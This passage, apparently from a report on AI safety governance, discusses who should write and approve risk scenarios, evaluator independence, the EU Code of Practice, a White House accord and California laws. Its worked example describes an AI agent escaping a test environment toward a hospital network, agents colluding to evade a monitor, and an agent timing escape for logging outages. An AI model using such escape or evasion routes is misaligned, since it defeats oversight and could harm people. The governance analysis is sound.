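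These projects are useful, and OpenAI calls them a first phase, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But they fall short of what Altman promised. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four firms will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. None of the projects, as OpenAI has described them, would show the board who removed a hospital from a scenario.

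Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can't remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. However, Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. This still leaves a gap, because an engineer's suspicion that a scenario had become too mild might be hard to establish without OpenAI's confirmation.

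Employees also have to feel safe talking to the evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said publicly that they believed they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Outsiders can't tell which account is right, but Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. A company could reduce that fear by giving staff written permission to discuss any safety matter with the embedded team.

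Anthropic compares its scheme to bank supervisors placing examiners inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners work for a public authority that can give orders, while METR can only publish. Working inside a company also does not guarantee scepticism. At Silicon Valley Bank, supervisors with legal powers and extensive access still accepted the managers' mild description of the cash shortfall.

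### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

Calling an evaluator independent is easy, but few studies have tested what makes evaluators report honestly. One was in Gujarat, India, where some polluting factories must commission a yearly environmental audit. Traditionally, the factory chose and paid the auditor, and the regulator received the report.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the regulator to change this for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). For two years, they assigned auditors to these factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a common pool. Independent engineers repeated a sample of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

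Auditors under the old system reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but repeat measurements put the figure at 59 per cent. The reported readings clustered just below the limit, as the earlier model of shading predicts.

Auditors in the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful in the new one, so the difference wasn't only due to hiring more honest people. The factories also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, and the dirtiest ones made most of the reductions.

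The experiment tested all the changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. In the terms of the earlier model, an auditor who might lose next year's contract has a personal cost of delivering bad news, D. Random assignment and the common pool remove most of D, and the repeat measurements raise k, the expected penalty for a false report.

Random assignment would be the hardest part to copy at an AI company. So far the companies have chosen their own reviewers, and only a few groups have the necessary skills. A body such as Anthropic's Trust could approve five or six groups and complete their security checks in advance, then draw one by lot for each report. The same groups would review often, but a company couldn't punish a harsh one by choosing another.

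A common pool would solve part of the payment problem. Anthropic directly pays Accenture, the consulting firm it named as its first embedded evaluator. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, according to its *Featured Research*, but AI companies have given it access and free use of their models. An invitation is valuable to an organisation that studies unreleased models even without a fee, and a common pool can't fix this while the company decides whom to invite. The rules would have to guarantee access to whichever reviewer was drawn, including one who had criticised the company the year before.

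A second team could practically recheck some of the evidence, but only with the same access as the first. It could rerun a sample of the tests, recount a survey, or try again to reach the internet from inside the test environment. METR did something like this when it found the miscounted answer in Anthropic's survey. But nobody routinely checks METR in the same way, and heavy redactions prevent the public from doing so.

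Paying reviewers for accuracy would work badly for the most important estimates, such as the probability of an AI catastrophe, because nobody can check them the way an engineer can check a chimney reading, by measuring again within weeks. The company could reward accuracy on facts that soon become known, such as how long staff take to notice an escaped agent in a drill, but reviewers might then spend too much of their time on those facts.

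There is some evidence that AI reviewers are already more honest than Gujarat's old auditors. METR said publicly that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, even though Anthropic could have vetoed the review. But the arrangement still depended on the character of the people involved, and the Gujarat results suggest that a company shouldn't rely on character as the market for reviews grows.

Honest audits also had consequences in Gujarat because the regulator could penalise or close factories. An AI company that receives a critical review can publish it and still go ahead with the release.

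### Audit laws and who may audit

A law could make audits compulsory and attach consequences to them, so that a company could not decline an audit when it expected a bad result. Illinois SB 315 provides for independent audits of whether large frontier developers comply with their own safety frameworks. But if the developer chooses and pays the auditor, the law recreates the conditions that failed in Gujarat. A company could also comply fully with a framework that omits escapes from test environments, and never write a scenario about them.

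Two California bills focus on the outside organisations that assess AI. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. Developers of certified models would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over harm their models caused. That protection would have encouraged companies to seek certification, but also to choose the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and would give people a way to report an auditor's misconduct. A register makes bad auditors easier to trace, but a board can't use it to judge whether an auditor understands AI agents.

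Outside parties who want to do this work disagree about who is qualified. Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) criticises the voluntary White House accord because it calls for independent assessors without defining independence or competence. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties, outside checks on the assessors' quality and, where appropriate, accreditation. These demands are sensible and would also favour firms like hers.

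A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that anyone embedded in an AI company shouldn't have other significant business with it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* contrasts this with the case of Accenture, which has run a joint business group with Anthropic under a December 2025 partnership. Accenture would probably struggle to meet Anthropic's standard for reviewers of its Risk Reports. The evaluators have an interest too, since a ban on commercial ties would exclude some of their largest rivals. Their argument is still the better supported of the two, because Gujarat's auditors misreported even though they were qualified professionals.

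Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, is hard to classify. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly refused, which suggests it is independent, but OpenAI's interest in buying it makes OpenAI more than an ordinary client.

Technical skill also has limits. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it is very difficult to infer much from test results about situations outside the test, and Stanford researcher Anka Reuel called the evaluation of several interacting agents "a mess". A team for the escape scenario therefore needs auditors as well as AI researchers, and none of them should be seeking other business from the company.

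## Dividing the work among several owners

None of the five candidates has all three of the qualities that scenario analysis needs.

| Candidate | Independence from the release | Access to technical detail | Power to get a result acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product and research teams | Their managers usually answer for the release date | They built the system and learn of changes the same day | They can start repairs at once, but can also set a warning aside |
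| Independent risk function | Its staff have no launch target, though executives may control their pay | Its staff can read logs and run tests, but start out knowing less than the engineers | It can delay a release only if the company's rules allow it |
| Internal audit | Auditors report to the board and make no management decisions | Auditors may ask for any record, but few of them understand AI agents | Auditors can warn the board, but can't vouch for a scenario they have rewritten |
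| Board risk committee | Most members have no executive job, though some have business ties to the company | Members meet a few times a year and rely on what others tell them | The committee can overrule the chief executive if it hears of a problem in time |
| Outside parties | They have no launch to protect, but may want another invitation | The company usually decides what they see and for how long | They can publish criticism, but only a public authority can give orders |

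The possible owners have different weaknesses, so a company can cover most of these by giving the six decisions to different people. But every handover creates a new risk that an important fact won't reach the person who needs it, as happened at OpenAI with the agents' message board. Two schemes, one European and one American, already divide this kind of work.

### The European Union's Code of Practice

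The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is a voluntary way for companies to show that they are meeting their binding duties under the EU's AI Act, but following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Its safety chapter covers only models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones on the market. In the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting say they assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would have such models. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025.

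Under Measure 2.2, a company writes "appropriate" scenarios for each systemic risk it has identified. The measure is one sentence long and doesn't specify who should write them.

Measure 8.1 separates four responsibilities. Oversight means supervising the whole process, and ownership means managing the risks. Support and monitoring means helping the owners and watching how they do it, while assurance means telling the board whether the process is adequate. Companies may allocate these to suit their own structure, but the Code also describes one arrangement that regulators will presume to be good enough:

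- A board committee, or another suitable independent body, oversees the process.
- Executives such as the head of research or the head of product own the risks, and pass narrower responsibilities down to their managers.
- An executive such as a chief risk officer supports and monitors the process and conducts the risk assessments. This person must not also run research or product development.
- Somebody such as the head of internal audit provides assurance, with outside help where appropriate.

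On the most natural reading, the risk officer is responsible for the scenarios, because the Code treats writing them as part of identifying risks, which is in turn part of assessing risks. But the measure's general definition of ownership also includes managing the assessment process, so a head of product could argue that the product team should write the scenarios and the officer should only comment. In the example, the choice between the hospital scenario and the defaced website would then move from the officer to the head of product, who has the most to lose if the hospital is chosen.

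The Code is clearer about omissions. Its definition of a model includes versions with few or no safeguards, so a company would struggle to justify a scenario that covered only the version customers use. It also requires managers and directors to make sure the people with these responsibilities get enough staff, money, information and computing power. A risk officer, for example, would need the computing power to rerun the engineers' tests.

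Measure 8.1 doesn't settle what happens when the risk officer and the head of product disagree. A company has to explain to the EU's AI Office how it decided to go ahead with a model. The explanation isn't due until the model goes on the market, so the AI Office might first learn of a dispute on release day.

### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord is voluntary and one page long, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

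The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's four layers. The first is a set of controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that keep them from hacking into other systems. The second is an internal team that checks that the controls "are operating as intended", and the third is an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing. The fourth is an independent board committee that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

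The second and third layers test whether the controls work as designed, but not whether the company designed them for the right danger. Suppose engineers built the monitor in the example to raise an alert within ten minutes when one agent behaves suspiciously. The internal team and the auditor could both confirm that it does. But if nobody had written a scenario in which agents in separate tests work together, neither would have a reason to check whether the monitor would detect that. The accord doesn't mention scenarios or assign anyone to write them. It also doesn't require the internal team to be separate from the product team, or give anyone the right to delay a release.

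The reporting lines are the best part of the accord. The committee hears from the auditors as well as from the people who run the controls, so executives are not its only source. However, Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no common auditor or single testing method. If each company chooses its own auditor, the accord repeats the arrangement that produced false readings in Gujarat.

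On 3 December the companies and the administration agreed on some dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to form its internal team and hire its external auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then too. The auditors could therefore start a month before the standards they will audit against are agreed.

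Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) reports that the companies will coordinate this work through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and that they stressed the need for auditing standards. If the forum writes those standards, the companies will be setting the rules for their own audits.

ITPro reports that OpenAI says its November agreements with four outside evaluators support its commitments under the accord. The evaluators can see source code and monitoring systems, but their projects don't cover how OpenAI chooses and approves its scenarios.

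### What California requires companies to publish

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but lets them decide most of its contents. The framework must describe the company's internal governance practices and how the company reviews its risk assessments before releasing a model or using it extensively internally. Under the law, a catastrophe can be a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, so an incident in which an agent disabled a hospital network might qualify.

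A reader of such a framework should be able to find out whether the company has a risk officer. But the law only requires the company to describe its governance and doesn't prescribe a particular kind, so a company could truthfully publish that its head of product writes, reviews and approves every scenario.

The penalties may also discourage companies from writing detailed frameworks. A company that breaks its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. If a company promises that its risk officer will sign every scenario, a missing signature is easy to prove, whereas almost any process would satisfy a promise of "appropriate review". Legislators could reduce this problem by requiring every framework to state a few facts, such as the job title of whoever sets the severity.

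California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on 16 November 2026, alleging a public nuisance and a breach of the state's unfair competition law. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports his claim that the attack was the predictable result of a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has found. The allegations are untested, but a trial could reveal who knew about the early warnings and who had the authority to stop the tests, which no published framework would show.

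### How the companies' frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues provide the most detailed comparison of what companies have promised. In their December 2025 study, since revised, they scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria covering how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risk. A score of 0 means the framework doesn't mention a practice, and 100 per cent means its provisions are exemplary. Phrases such as "may consider" earned less credit than firm commitments. One researcher first assessed the governance criteria, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency.

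The median score for governance was 20 per cent. The researchers calculated a "peer ceiling" of 75 per cent, the score a company would get by copying the best published provision on every criterion. Anthropic scored highest, with 49 per cent, followed by G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, with 38 and OpenAI with 35. Google DeepMind scored 12.

The gap between the median and the ceiling was wider for governance than for any other part of risk management. Stelling and colleagues suggest this is because companies could borrow governance practices from banking, aviation and nuclear power but mostly haven't, whereas some methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet. The individual scores fit that explanation. OpenAI got 90 per cent for both its board committee and its Safety Advisory Group, but zero for internal audit. Anthropic got 75 per cent for having an executive risk officer,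 and no other company got more than 25. Only G42 scored well for a risk committee of managers. No company had a central function coordinating all its risk management.

There are reasons to be cautious about these scores. The study discloses that SaferAI, where the researchers worked, based the criteria on its own proposals and helped G42 write its framework. The study also assessed Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which has since been rewritten. The scores measure what companies promise, and a high score isn't evidence that an arrangement works. Anthropic and OpenAI had the two highest overall scores, yet models from both companies broke into real organisations' systems in 2026, although good governance might have prevented worse incidents and both companies disclosed theirs.

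Experts broadly supported these arrangements. For *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (2023), Schuett and colleagues sent a survey to 92 people from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. On average, respondents agreed with all 50 statements about what companies should do, including having a chief risk officer, a board risk committee and an internal audit team. Ninety-eight per cent wanted risk assessments before release. But agreeing was easy because respondents judged each practice separately and did not have to choose between them or decide whose view should prevail shortly before a launch. The survey is now useful mainly as history, since it shows that the idea of dividing the work was familiar well before the incidents of 2026.

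### The escape scenario under a divided scheme

In the example, the company could divide the six decisions as follows. The release is due on day 21.

| Decision | Who acts | What they receive | What they produce | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the scenarios | Risk officer | Engineers' suspicions, incident records and the previous list | A dated list, with a reason for every case left out | Day 1 |
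| Setting the severity | Risk officer | The board committee's rule that an escape must reach a place where people could die | A one-page outcome: the agent reaches a hospital over a long weekend | Day 2 |
| Supplying the evidence | The engineer who built the test environment | The officer's written questions | A map of connections, the logs, and an estimate of how often both safeguards fail together | Days 3 to 8 |
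| Challenging the draft | The officer's two technical staff and an outside evaluator | The draft, the raw logs and their own access to the test environment | Written objections, each with a test that might settle it | Days 7 to 13 |
| Approving the final version | Head of product and risk officer | The scenario, the objections and both sides' estimates | Two signatures, or a statement of what they disagree about | Day 14 |
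| Checking the process | Internal audit | Every dated draft and the messages about it | A report to the board committee | Six to eight weeks, after the release |

The outside evaluator is included partly because the officer's staff may hesitate to criticise a severity their own boss set. The company would choose the evaluator from a pre-approved pool.

The head of product signs to confirm that the team has handed over all the relevant evidence and will pay for any repairs. The risk officer signs to confirm that the severity and the estimates are fair. If the team withheld a log, the head of product can't excuse it by pointing out that the risk officer also signed.

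Suppose that on day 14 the head of product and the officer disagree. The company's release limit for this scenario is a 1 in 1,000 chance that both safeguards fail when an agent tries to escape. The head of product estimates the chance at 1 in 10,000, and the officer estimates it at 1 in 100. The company's rules now put the release on hold and require the two to look for evidence before they ask anyone to choose between their estimates.

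On day 15 an engineer checks the logging service's records and finds outages totalling 24 hours over the past year. Both safeguards stop working during an outage, so an agent that tried to escape at a random moment would face no working safeguard at least 1 time in 365, and more often if it learned to wait for an outage. The true figure is well above the team's estimate, probably below the officer's, and over the limit. The engineers spend days 16 to 19 giving the traffic filter its own log. On day 20 the officer's staff switch off the old logging service and confirm that the filter still works. Both people sign on day 21, and the release goes ahead on time. If the repair had taken a week, the release would have slipped by a few days.

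Records can't settle every dispute. The head of product might also want to remove the hospital from the scenario because no agent has ever attacked one. That question goes to two members of the board committee, who must meet within three days and hear each side separately. The chief executive usually answers for the launch as well, and so can send them an opinion but can't make the decision. If the directors support the head of product, they record their reasons and their names, as NASA recorded who had accepted the risk of Discovery's launch in 2006. If they support the officer, the company can add safeguards or release a version that can't install software.

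### Several owners, less care

Dividing the work can make people less careful. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that adding guards to a nuclear site may make it less secure if each guard relies on the others. The same could happen with reviewers. Suppose a reviewer working alone misses 10 per cent of flaws. If adding a second reviewer makes each of them relax and miss 40 per cent, the pair will miss 16 per cent, assuming their errors are independent.

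Giving the reviewers different questions, as in the table above, reduces this danger. The technical staff could test the network while the outside evaluator examines the assumptions about the agent's behaviour, and each would write down their findings before seeing the other's. One named person should also be accountable for each decision.

Critics also say the three lines model reassures people who ought to be worried. The British banking commission that judged the model a failure in 2013 wrote that it had promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security" and that much of it had become box-ticking. JPMorgan Chase had a risk function, a group that reviewed models, and internal auditors in 2012, when traders in its investment office lost at least $6.2 billion. A Senate investigation found that the office had broken a risk limit that January, and that the bank's model reviewers had then approved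 a new model that cut the office's measured risk by about half.

More reviewers would not have helped if they had all trusted the new model. Reviewers who all read the same summary will all miss a flaw it leaves out, just as two safeguards that share a logging service will both fail when that service fails. So the reviewers in the example get the raw logs.

Auditors could also test whether the reviews work. Once or twice a year, they could plant a serious error, such as a safeguard that doesn't exist, in a practice scenario and see who finds it. If all the reviewers missed it, the company would know not to rely on them, though even a good result wouldn't show that the scheme prevents catastrophes.

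### Delay and small companies

The six steps take 14 days in the example when everyone agrees, and executives may object that this is too slow when a competitor is about to release a similar model. The company could do much of the work before its own model is finished, because the list, the severity and the map of connections don't depend on it. Only scenarios above the board's minimum severity need the full procedure.

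The objection is stronger when the release would make people safer. A new version might fix a weakness that attackers are already exploiting in the old one, and every day of review keeps the old one in use. The company could release an update after a short review if it only tightens safeguards or removes abilities. The risk officer would have to agree that the update does nothing else, or teams would start describing ordinary releases as safety fixes.

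The EU's Code has lighter terms for small companies, which may not have enough people for separate owners. One director can take on most of the oversight, and the board can periodically assess the process instead of relying on internal audit. The Code still calls for an executive to support and monitor the work, but its terms for small companies don't repeat the rule that this person must stay out of research and product development.

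Those terms make sense for paperwork, but a model from a company with 200 employees could escape just as easily as one from a company with 5,000. Even a small company should at least have one person answer for the release date and another set the severity. If it has no suitable executive, it could have a director with technical training set the severity and hire outsiders to challenge it. A different director would then need to approve the result.

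### Rotation and protected pay

The most practical difficulty is finding good challengers. They must understand AI agents well enough to dispute an engineer's account of them, and most people who can do that already build models or test them for safety. The accord adds to the shortage because it requires six companies to hire external auditors by the same date. A company that moved its best safety researchers into reviewing might weaken its safeguards while improving its scenarios.

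Rotating engineers through the risk function makes better use of the same people. Product teams would also benefit, because their engineers would return having learned to look for shared points of failure.

But an engineer who expects to return to a former boss has a reason to go easy on them. In the earlier model of shading, this restores some of the personal disadvantage of reporting a high score. The company can reduce that disadvantage by guaranteeing the engineer a job at the same level afterwards, on a team they have not reviewed. The board committee should set the engineer's salary and bonus at the start of the rotation, in line with what similar engineers earn, so that no executive can cut their pay after a harsh finding.

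Shares are harder to deal with than bonuses. Many engineers at AI companies hold equity that may be worth far more than their salary, and a delayed release could reduce its value whatever the committee decides about their bonus. The company could pay staff in the risk function more in cash and less in new shares. It could also stop them selling existing shares until a few years after their rotation ends, when some of the problems they missed would have come to light. Neither measure would make a reviewer indifferent to the company's success, and a company that took away equity altogether would struggle to recruit anyone good enough for the work.
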